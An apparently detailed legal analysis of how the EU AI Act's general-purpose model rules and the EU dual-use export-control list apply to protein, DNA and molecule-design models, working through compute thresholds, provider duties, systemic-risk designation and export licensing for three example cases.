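A team might train one model on both protein sequences and scientific papers, so that it can design a protein and answer questions about it in English. Because this model generates language, it meets the criterion in paragraph 17 if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. If it could write only one-line descriptions of proteins, the team could still argue that it is narrow, like the excluded model that only transcribes speech. That argument would fail if the model could also summarise papers, plan experiments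 and write code.

An assessor has to look at the output of Abkarino, the text-only chemistry model with time on Leonardo, to decide whether it is general-purpose. Its award of 610,000 hours would allow at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming those are GPU-hours. The model could well be general-purpose if it writes ordinary sentences about chemistry, but if it writes only molecular notation, it raises the same question as ESM3.

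The team could also keep the two models separate. A chatbot would take the user's request, send a sequence to the protein model and explain the result. When a company builds someone else's general-purpose model into its own product, the European Commission treats the original developer as the provider of the model and the company as the provider of the system. The protein model should keep its own classification, because connecting it to a chatbot does not change what it can do alone. The team's duties could be quite different from those for a single combined model, even though a customer might hardly notice which one they were using.

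### When modifying a model makes a team its provider

Many teams will train an existing language model further on biological data. The Commission considers such a team the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for the further training is one third of the compute used to train the original model.

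If the team does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

When the team updates all of the model's parameters, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

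So the team crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. One of the language models in the Commission's annex has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. A team could train it on up to 6 trillion more, using about 38,000 H100-hours, before becoming the model's provider. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be 5 trillion tokens, or about 167,000 H100-hours.

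A Fast Lane award is therefore too small to train a 10²³ FLOP model from scratch, but a team could use one to modify a small language model enough to become the provider of the modified model. If the fixed amount applied, about 23,000 GPU-hours would be enough. Few biology teams are likely to go that far, since that much fine-tuning would use about as many tokens as recent protein models use in their entire training. The European Commission also expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

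Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's biological hazards. A short round of training on data about dangerous viruses might change those hazards while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the AI Office could still argue that such a modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. But a team that relied on the published figure would have little reason to expect this.

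The one-third rule applies only when the original model is general-purpose. A team that fine-tunes a protein model that isn't general-purpose has to assess the result under Article 3(63) as a new model.

### The three cases

The DNA model in case 1 is the hardest to classify. Its training compute of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP is more than three times the threshold, but it does not meet paragraph 17 because it generates DNA rather than human language. Under paragraph 20, the AI Office could still argue that the model is general-purpose, citing its 30 billion parameters and the range of tasks it might perform, such as scoring mutations, locating genes and writing new sequences. The consortium can reply that all of these tasks are operations on DNA. It can also cite the Commission's view that research-only models from academic groups are not typical of what the Act should cover, although that view is not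 an exemption.

The model is probably not general-purpose under the current guidelines. Before the release, the consortium should record its reasons for this conclusion, including the tasks it tested and how well the model performed on each. If the AI Office disagreed, the consortium's coordinator would usually be the provider. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Training the model to also answer questions in English would greatly weaken the consortium's position.

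The start-up's protein model in case 2 is not general-purpose on the Commission's criterion, because it used less than a fifth of the threshold compute and generates no human language. Its 3 billion parameters fit Recital 98, so one could argue under paragraph 20 that it is general-purpose, but the model would need a range of abilities comparable to ESM3's. If the start-up added a chatbot based on another company's language model, it would become the provider of the combined system but not of the language model. Even if it used another 12,500 GPU-hours to fine-tune that language model, the fine-tuning compute would stay below the fixed amount of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

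The molecule generator in case 3 is outside the definition on any reasonable interpretation. It has 100 million parameters, a tenth of the figure in Recital 98, and its training compute is about 33,000 times below the threshold. Proposing molecules is also a narrow task. Counting SMILES as a language would not change the result. Nor would the hundreds of trial versions the company made, because each is a separate model.

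## What a provider must do if the model is general-purpose

A provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four duties, all concerning documents. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Only this extra duty requires anyone to examine whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

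### The four ordinary duties

The table lists the duties in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* and applies them to a model trained on sequence databases.

| Duty | Who gets the result | What it means for a sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | A record of the databases, the filtering, the tests, the training compute and the energy used |
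| Information for downstream developers | Anyone who wants to build the model into an AI system | Which organisms the data cover, how long a sequence the model accepts and where its predictions are unreliable |
| Copyright policy | Nobody in particular, but the provider must have one | A check of each database's terms, including any refusal of data mining |
| Summary of the training content | The public | A description of the sequence collections, on the AI Office's template |

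The technical documentation takes the most work. Annex XI, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists its minimum contents. The provider has to explain where the data came from, how it cleaned and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. In a DNA database, a typical bias would be thousands of nearly identical genomes from one well-studied bacterium and very few from soil microbes. A team that removed human viruses from its data would record this as filtering, but a team that kept them would only have to describe the scope of its data, not justify the choice.

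Teams should collect information about compute and energy use during training. They can calculate the training compute from the GPU-hours in the EuroHPC machine's job logs, which they need to save before the hosting centre deletes their workspace. If the energy use is unknown, Annex XI lets providers estimate it from the computing used.

The provider's copyright policy must cover "copyright and related rights" and respect any rights holder who has opted out of text and data mining. A natural DNA sequence is unlikely to have copyright protection because nobody wrote it, but the notes that curators write about it may be protected, and EU law also gives the makers of databases certain rights. Complying should take little work for a team that uses open public archives, and more for a company that licenses a commercial enzyme collection.

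Providers can use the Act's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter covers the first two duties (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*), and another chapter covers the copyright policy (European Commission, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider without a systemic-risk model can sign up to only these two chapters.

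None of the four duties requires the provider to assess the model's hazards. The provider must document the results of its tests, but it may choose to test only how accurately the model finds genes. It must describe any acceptable-use policy, but Article 53 does not require it to have one. A biosecurity researcher could learn from the public summary that the training data included a large collection of human viruses, but by then the model would already be on the market.

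Annex XI mentions risk once, in requiring documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The AI Office could cite this phrase to ask for more detail about a model trained on data about dangerous viruses, but the provider would still not have to decide whether releasing the model was wise.

### What an open-source release changes

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, so a research-only licence would probably not qualify. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

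The copyright policy, the public summary and cooperation with the authorities remain compulsory. The Commission can also ask any provider for additional information it needs to assess compliance, so a team that relies on the relief would be wise to keep basic records of its training.

Releasing a general-purpose model as open source also exempts providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative in the EU beforehand. This could matter to a EuroHPC project led from Türkiye or the United Kingdom.

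Under the relief, a team that publishes a hazardous model's weights for anyone to download has only two of the four duties. If it instead approves each user individually, which is safer, it probably has all four. The difference is only some paperwork, but it gives teams a small incentive to choose the riskier option. The relief does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### How a model comes to pose a systemic risk

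The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the H100 rate used for the three cases, this threshold equals about 7 million GPU-hours, or 28 times the training run in case 1. A company that used the Large Scale maximum on MareNostrum 5 for a year would reach about 60% of the threshold. A gigafactory with 75,000 H100 chips could in principle pass the threshold in four days.

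A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

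- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and the training compute
- the types of input and output, with "biological sequences" as an example
- the results of capability tests, including how many tasks the model can do without further training
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

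The criteria on users are based on the number of registered users, so they suit online services better than downloadable models. Thousands of laboratories could run an openly released DNA model without registering, and none of them would be counted.

Comparing capabilities is also difficult because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which are chatbots. A DNA model cannot answer a question in English, but it may be better than any chatbot at designing a genome. The Commission could avoid the comparison by relying on the model's impact, since Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "capabilities or an impact".

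Both routes apply only to general-purpose models, because Article 51 classifies no others and, under the Act's definition, a risk is systemic only if it is tied to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The Commission could not use Article 51 against a narrow model that only predicted how viruses escape immunity, however dangerous it was. Qureshi and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate such models directly, though they acknowledge that this would take a long time.

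The Commission would also need evidence. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. But their ratings are subjective, and they did not test them by measurement. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The ratings might justify a closer look at ESM3, but they are weak support for a legal decision.

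The Commission does not appear to have designated any biological model by early December 2026. Qureshi and colleagues discuss designation only as a possibility. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so teams can check whether this has changed.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A team that trains on a public supercomputer would depend on the hosting centre for part of that protection.

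The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. It covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security measures and incident reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Qureshi and colleagues point out that its appendices focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so companies that sign the Code have to assess and mitigate them. A recital of the Act also mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons.

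Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Providers that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

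The provider carries out the assessment itself and does not need approval before releasing the model. The AI Office can test the model, and the Commission can demand safeguards or a withdrawal. The provider's assessment and these outside checks together amount to a hazard review, although the outside checks may not happen until after release.

### How much discretion providers keep

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), from the AI governance institute GovAI, found that these rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office.

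Oversight is harder because the AI Office cannot easily compare results from providers that use different test methods, baselines and reporting formats. Providers have also mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which offer selected users different terms. The AI Office also has limited information about what providers do when they find a new biological risk, before or after release.

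GovAI makes nine recommendations. For example, it recommends that providers link each level of dangerous capability to a specific response, report in a standard format how much help a model gives an attacker, test trusted access versions, and monitor models after release. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

Even good reports would leave open the scientific problem of how to judge whether a developer's safeguards are effective. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report from June, found no agreed way to do this.

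The AI Office is paying for better tests. According to SecureBio (2026), it has hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is developing the biological evaluations. GovAI is also a member, so it knows the subject well but has an interest in more testing. It is unclear whether the tests will suit models that produce only sequences, such as DNA models, which can't be tested by asking for laboratory advice in English.

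### Dates, powers and fines

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and demand corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even one without systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, however, the Commission would probably have to base such a request on a breach of the documentation duties, since the provider has no duty to control hazards.

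The AI Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". Its first formal requests to AI companies concerned security and were not findings against them, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches of the Act, small companies face the lower of the two amounts, and each country decides how far to fine public bodies. Article 101 contains neither rule, so a start-up or a public university could face the €15 million maximum. Fines must still be proportionate, and the Commission must show intent or negligence.

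The amending law changed little for these providers and left the four duties in Article 53, the 10²⁵ threshold and the four duties in Article 55 as they were. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes.

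The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A university that put its own general-purpose DNA model behind a public website would normally answer to the AI Office for both the model and the service.

### Who the provider is when a consortium uses a public machine

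In a consortium, one university might design a model, another might train it and a third might upload the weights under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider, but this depends on the facts. If the weights appear under the name of a member that also led the development, that member may be the better candidate.

The consortium could also be the provider, even if it is not a legal entity. The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", and its rules on information requests expressly cover providers without legal personality. If the consortium is such a provider, the people authorised to represent it must answer the Commission's requests.

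Before the release, the consortium agreement should name who will update the documents, reply to the AI Office and take the model down if necessary. Research consortia usually break up when their funding ends, but a model can stay online for years.

EuroHPC and the hosting centre will not normally be providers. They supply computing time and technical support, but they do not commission the model or release it under their names. Acknowledging the supercomputer in a paper does not change this. A hosting centre could become a provider if it joined the consortium, helped to develop the model and published it under its own name. EuroHPC could become one if it paid a contractor to build a model and released it under the EuroHPC name.

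As a result, the organisations that run the computers have no duties under Article 53 or 55 for the models their users train. The Commission's power to request documents about a general-purpose model also applies to the provider. If the AI Office wanted the training logs of a model trained on Leonardo, it would have to request them under this power from the consortium, not from CINECA.

### Case 1 as a general-purpose model

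The DNA model in case 1 is probably not general-purpose. If the AI Office decided it was, and the free release counted as a commercial activity, the consortium would have to comply from the day it uploaded the weights, because the longer deadline covers only models released before August 2025.

If the consortium released the model under a genuine open-source licence, it would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The summary would describe the genome collections that supplied the 2 trillion tokens, including any viral genomes. The consortium would not have to test whether the model could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

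At 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission could still consider designating it as a model with systemic risk. Its 30 billion parameters, large dataset and DNA output would all count towards designation, but its reach would be hard to show. The scientific panel could send an alert if it suspected a concrete risk at EU level.

Designation would end the open-source relief and bring in the Article 55 duties, but probably only after people had downloaded the model, because the development-phase exemption covers the consortium's work until release. The Commission could then ask the consortium to withdraw the model, and the consortium could delete the public page, but it could not retrieve the downloaded copies. If the consortium instead ran the model on its own servers for approved researchers, it would have more documents to prepare, but it could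 still add safeguards or shut the model down.

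## Checking the model against the EU's list of dual-use items

A model may need a licence to leave the EU whether or not the AI Act applies to it. Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation lists the items that always need an export licence. It doesn't name AI models or their weights, but a model can still count as listed "technology" if it holds specific information for developing or producing a listed item, such as a dangerous virus. General protein, DNA and molecule models probably aren't covered, but a model tuned to improve a listed pathogen might be.

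### How the list is built

Annex I has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The version of Annex I in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) lists pathogens and chemicals in category 1 (special materials) and equipment for handling them in category 2 (materials processing). Each category has five parts: A for systems and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

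An entry's number also shows where the control came from. Its last three digits are in the 300s for controls from the Australia Group and in the 400s for controls from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Entry 1C351, for example, is in part C of category 1 and comes from the Australia Group.

The Australia Group is the main source of the list's entries on biology and chemistry. It is an informal body in which 42 countries and the EU harmonise their export controls so that trade does not contribute to chemical or biological weapons (Australia Group, 2026). In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) calls the group's lists de facto international standards. Three other groups cover missiles, nuclear items, and conventional arms and related technology, the last of these being the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU itself is a member of only the Australia Group among the four (European Commission,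 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

The Commission adds these groups' decisions to Annex I by delegated act, a law it adopts itself, which the Parliament and the Council then have two months to examine. The process takes about a year. The autumn 2024 update included decisions from 2023, according to the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), and the next two updates followed the same pattern. If the Australia Group agreed on an entry for biological models at its next plenary, in mid-2027, the entry would probably reach Annex I in late 2028. The group has not announced any such plan. After its 2026 plenary, it reported only that participants had discussed AI and noted "both its benefits and risks", the same words it had used in 2025.

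The Commission can also add controls before a group formally agrees to them. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) describes how the groups struggled to keep their lists up to date. In 2025 the Commission therefore added controls that all member states had accepted as participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, although the arrangement had not yet adopted them. These entries have numbers in the 500s, such as 4A506 for quantum computers, and the 2025 update was the first to include them, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The same route might work for AI models if every member state accepted a commitment to control them.

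### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The November 2025 update added peptide synthesisers, machines that make short chains of amino acids, as entry 2B352.j, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The matching entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of a peptide. For a chain of ten amino acids, that is about a gram.

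A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 14 September, and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that the Commission published it on 19 November as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288. The update incorporates the Australia Group's 2025 decisions, but neither account mentions an AI model, a pathogen or a biological instrument. The only chemical they name is 1,1,3,3-tetramethylguanidine, a strong organic base. Most of the other additions concern chipmaking, advanced processors and aerospace.

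Both accounts are summaries, and the Commission also revised some technical definitions and control parameters. A team with a borderline model should therefore read the relevant entries and definitions in the new text. The new controls on processors apply to the chips and don't extend to a model just because someone trained it on those chips.

### Whether a model is software or technology

Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. The code that runs a model clearly fits this definition, but Annex I does not settle whether the weights do. They are a long table of numbers that do nothing until the code uses them. However, they determine what the code computes, so one could argue that the code and weights together make up the program.

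The EU's list defines technology as "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of goods. This information can take the form of technical assistance, such as training or consulting, or technical data, such as "models", "algorithms" and "tables". "Models" appears alongside blueprints and diagrams, so the drafters were probably not thinking of neural networks, but a neural network's weights could plausibly be technical data of one of these kinds. The Australia Group's definition is nearly identical but leaves out algorithms.

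Whether a design model's weights count as software or technology matters because category 1 has only six software entries, and none covers software for developing or producing pathogens or toxic chemicals. The closest, 1D003, covers software that enables equipment to detect biological or chemical warfare agents. Entry 1E001 might apply to the weights if they are technology, but nothing in category 1 applies if they are only software, however closely they relate to a listed virus.

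An exporter can defend the software label by citing the Australia Group's rule that software controls apply only "where specifically indicated". None of the group's entries for biological equipment indicates software for designing pathogens in general. A licensing authority can reply that Annex I does not prevent an item from carrying both labels, and that technical data are still technical data when a computer reads them. For the weights alone, the authority seems to have the better argument, because a file of learned numbers is more like stored data than instructions. No EU court appears to have ruled on the question.

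A team usually sends more than model weights. It may also send code, training data, laboratory protocols and advice from staff, and each part needs its own classification. A protocol for producing a listed toxin far more clearly counts as "technology" under the dual-use rules than the model it accompanies.

### The entries closest to a scientific model

| Entry | What it covers | How it relates to a model |
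|---|---|---|
| 1C350 | Chemicals that can serve as precursors for chemical weapons | Covers the substances, not predictions about them |
| 1C351 | Named human and animal pathogens and toxins | Covers the organisms and toxins themselves |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms with certain genes from listed agents | Covers physical DNA or RNA, not a sequence on a computer |
| 1C354 | Named plant pathogens | Could matter for crop models |
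| 1C450 | Toxic chemicals such as phosgene, and further precursors | Defines some precursors as families |
| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing any of the above | The most likely entry for a specialised model |
| 2B352 | Biological equipment, including synthesisers for DNA, RNA and peptides | Covers the machines |
| 2D352 | Software for listed DNA and RNA synthesisers | Could cover a design program made for such a machine |

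The entries in part C apply to physical items. Annex I, for example, lists microorganisms only as live cultures or as material deliberately contaminated with them. These entries don't cover a model that can write the genome of a listed virus, so any control on the model has to come from a software or technology entry.

Entry 2D352 is the only one of these that deals with biological design software. The Australia Group's version applies to software designed for a listed synthesiser and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The synthesiser must be at least partly automated and designed to make continuous stretches of DNA or RNA more than 500 letters long. Most genes are longer than 500 letters; a protein of 300 amino acids needs 900. The Australia Group's limit has no legal force in the EU until an update adopts it, so manufacturers should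 use the limit in the current EU text.

A DNA model that only writes sequences meets neither condition for the software control, because its developers did not design it for a synthesiser and it cannot build anything. If a company combined the model with a program that divides each sequence into fragments and operates the synthesiser, the package might need a licence even though the model alone would not. The Australia Group has no matching software entry for peptide synthesisers, so a similar package for peptides would be harder to control as software.

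### What "required" technology means

Entry 1E001 covers technology for the "development" or "production" of the materials in the table. Development includes design, design research and design data, so computer work can count before anyone makes anything in a laboratory. A model that only recognises a listed virus in a patient's sample is for neither development nor production.

A general note in Annex I limits the control to technology "required" for the listed item, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Australia Group uses a looser phrase, technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens and toxins. An EU exporter has to apply the EU test, even though a model trained on a listed virus is easily associated with that virus.

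Machine tools show how the test normally works. Annex I lists certain lathes that can return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres. The know-how that improves a lathe from 2 micrometres to 0.9 is required technology, but the know-how for painting its casing is not, even though the factory needs both.

A general protein model is closer to basic engineering knowledge. It could help someone working on a listed toxin, but it would help someone working on a laundry detergent enzyme in the same way. Nothing in the weights is "peculiarly responsible" for the toxin, and patterns common to all proteins are hardly "specific information" about it. The same reasoning applies to a general DNA model or molecule generator.

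The model's many harmless uses would not be enough to keep it off the list. Under the general note, required technology stays under control even when it also applies to goods that need no licence. A model that did contain the key information for producing a listed toxin would still be controlled, even if it were also useful for making detergents.

The definition depends on what the information makes possible, not on what the developers intended. If a general DNA model turned out to be much better than any other tool at redesigning one listed virus, an authority could argue that it held required technology, even though nobody had tuned it for that virus. A team can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on a listed agent with its accuracy on a harmless relative. Similar scores suggest general knowledge, while much higher accuracy on the listed agent is a reason to consult the licensing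 authority. A biosecurity specialist should plan the comparison, since the results could also be sensitive.

### A model tuned to a listed agent

The hardest case is a general protein model that a team trains further on data about one listed virus, until it can propose changes that improve one of the virus's properties. Even if the team only wants to prepare a vaccine for future variants, there is a strong argument that the model needs a licence. Design work counts as development, Annex I defines microorganisms to include those that are "enhanced or modified", and the further training has put information about that virus into the weights.

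The exporter could respond that a pathogen entry sets no performance level comparable to 0.9 micrometres. The entry names an organism, which needs a licence whether or not anyone has improved it, so it is unclear which controlled characteristic the model achieves or extends. The exporter could also deny that the information is "necessary", because a laboratory might find the same changes by experiment.

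Neither argument is safe to rely on. If a named organism had no controlled characteristics, 1E001 would cover no technology for pathogens, yet the entry expressly applies to everything in part C. The argument about necessity would also exclude many blueprints, because engineers can often work out a design without them, but blueprints are the first example of technical data in Annex I. A team with such a model should treat it as listed until the licensing authority says otherwise.

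The tuning method may affect how much of the model is controlled. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learns during tuning in a small separate file called an adapter. Because "required" refers only to the portion responsible for the controlled capability, the adapter could need a licence while the original model kept its own classification. If the team instead updated all the weights, what the model learned would be hard to separate from the original model, and the authority would probably consider the whole file.

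Biological entries mostly name known organisms and toxins, so dangerous new agents may fall outside them. A model that designed an entirely new virus, with none of the genes that 1C353 covers, could be more dangerous than one that improved a known virus, yet 1E001 would be less likely to apply to it. The chemical entries leave a smaller gap because 1C450 defines some precursors by a shared structural feature, and so can cover a molecule that nobody has made yet. For agents outside every entry, the remaining control is usually the catch-all.

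Results that users generate with the model need a separate check. A finished design for a modified version of a listed toxin is much closer to a blueprint than the model's weights are, so it could count as "technology" under the list even if the model does not.

### What "not listed" means

Qureshi and colleagues write that the EU's dual-use regime does "not currently list biological AI model weights or software". This is right for weights, in that no entry names them, and nothing in the summaries of the 2026 update suggests that this has changed. The claim is slightly too broad for software, because entry 2D352 covers some biological design software and does not exclude programs that use AI.

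The statement also doesn't rule out that a biological model could need a licence under Annex I. Controls on technology have never depended on naming each kind of file. A drawing of a listed machine can need a licence even if no entry mentions that drawing, and the same reasoning could apply to weights that hold required information. Qureshi and colleagues want an explicit entry for biological foundation models. It would mainly affect general models, which the present test for required technology leaves out. For a model tuned to a listed agent, it would replace a disputed interpretation with a clear rule.

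### National lists

Member states can add items to national lists, and other member states can then require a licence for exports of the same items. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) summarises the July 2026 compilation, which contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Dutch list focuses on chipmaking equipment. Spain's is broader and includes quantum computers, surveillance systems and materials related to explosives. None of the three lists appears to cover AI models.

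Finland's national list comes closest to covering the model, because it includes high-performance chips such as GPUs, as well as related computers and technology. A company shipping GPU servers from Finland to a country outside the EU might need a Finnish licence. A protein model trained on LUMI would not count as technology for those chips. According to Lester, the definitions in Annex I also apply to the national lists, and the model holds no information about how to develop or produce a GPU.

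Hogan Lovells also names France, Germany, Italy and Sweden among the countries with national controls. A team should check the current list of the country it exports from, and whether that country applies any other member state's list. For a consortium, the controls that apply could depend on which partner sends the file.

### The three cases

The DNA model in case 1 is probably not on the list. Its developers trained it on many kinds of genomes and did not design it to run a synthesiser. The training data may include some listed viruses, but that alone does not make the weights required technology. A thousand viral genomes of 30,000 letters each would make up only 0.0015% of the 2 trillion tokens, if each token is one letter. That share is not a legal test, and a small amount of data can have a large effect, so the consortium should also compare the model's performance on listed and harmless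 viruses. If the consortium plans to release a second version tuned to a listed virus, it has to classify that version separately. Later tuning by someone else would not change the classification of the original model.

The start-up's protein model in case 2 is also unlikely to be on the list. The weights stay on the company's servers, so its main concern is the output customers receive. Stability scores for an industrial enzyme are not a problem under Annex I, but a new design for a listed toxin might be technology under 1E001. The company could check each submitted sequence against the listed toxins and have a person review any match before the customer gets a result. It should also brief its support staff, because "technical assistance" includes consulting. An employee who advised a customer on how to produce a listed toxin could be supplying technology even without using the model.

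The molecule generator in case 3 is not on the list if the company has trained it only to propose ordinary drug candidates. But the company made hundreds of versions and needs to classify the one it is sending. If a second training stage, like the one in AstraZeneca's REINVENT, rewarded similarity to a listed chemical or family of precursors, the weights could contain required technology. A version rewarded for toxicity in general would be harder to classify, because many of the poisons it proposed might not be on any list. The company should record what each version was rewarded for. It should also check everything else it is sending its partner, since a document explaining how to make a listed precursor could need a licence even if the weights did not.

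## Deciding whether sharing the model needs an export licence

Sending a model's weights to someone outside the EU is an export, even if nobody pays for them. The team needs a licence if the weights count as a listed item and no exception applies. The team can also need a licence for an unlisted model if the licensing authority sees a link to a weapons programme. Most general biology and chemistry models need no licence on either ground. The decision is harder when a model is tuned to a listed pathogen or toxin, or when the recipient's purpose is doubtful.

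### Which acts count as exports

Under Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. It also includes making software or technology "available in an electronic form" to people or organisations there, or describing technology to them over the phone. The exporter is whoever decides to send the file or make it available, whether that is an individual researcher, a university or a company.

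| Act | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Emailing the weights, or a link to them, to a partner outside the EU | Yes |
| Giving a partner abroad an account that can open the weights | Yes, even if the partner never downloads them |
| Running an online service that returns only outputs | Probably not for the weights; yes for outputs that are themselves technology |
| Uploading the weights to a public website | Yes, on the European Commission's interpretation |
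| Letting a visiting researcher use the model inside the EU | Not until the visitor leaves with the weights or keeps access to them |

An email can be an export. BAFA, Germany's export licensing authority, gives the example of a German scientist who emails an Indian colleague results on a new way to grow the Nipah virus. Storing listed weights on a cloud server outside the EU may also count as transmission, and therefore as an export, even if the team has no recipient in mind. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's compliance guidance for research organisations, suggests end-to-end encryption for such files.

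An online service probably doesn't make a model "available" if customers can use it but never receive the weights, although the definition doesn't settle this. The European Commission says technology is controlled because a recipient who acquires the know-how can then produce as many items as it likes. A customer who receives one stability score has not acquired the model. The outputs still need to be checked separately against the list.

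A visitor from outside the EU can work with a listed model at a European university without this counting as an export. Going home with a copy of the model, or with a password that still works, requires an export licence. The university can prevent continued access through the password by closing the account on the visitor's last day.

### Remote access to a EuroHPC machine

EuroHPC's eligibility rules do not affect export law. Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom are outside the EU's customs territory, so giving a user there access to listed weights on LUMI or Leonardo is an export. The European Commission also considers it an export when a European employee opens listed files on the home server during a business trip outside the EU. The employee generally needs a licence before travelling, although some member states ask whether anyone else will get access abroad.

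Whether giving a partner access counts as an export depends on which files their account can open. A Turkish partner who can submit jobs but cannot read the project's model folder has not received the weights. Members of a shared project account can often read each other's files, so a principal investigator who adds a foreign collaborator may export every model in the folder without noticing.

It is less clear who the exporter is when a foreign user trains its own model. CureCraft, the Turkish company with time on MareNostrum 5, will presumably download its finished protein model from Spain. If that model were listed, CureCraft would seem to be the exporter, because it decides on the transfer. It would apply to the Spanish authority for a licence, because an exporter based outside the EU applies where the item is located.

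However, if a contract gives someone outside the EU the right to dispose of an item, EU rules treat the contracting party inside the EU as the exporter. If an agreement on computing time were such a contract, the hosting centre or EuroHPC might need the licence. The hosting centre could reply that it supplies computing time and never had a model to sell. That seems the better argument, but a centre with many foreign users would benefit from settling the point in its user terms.

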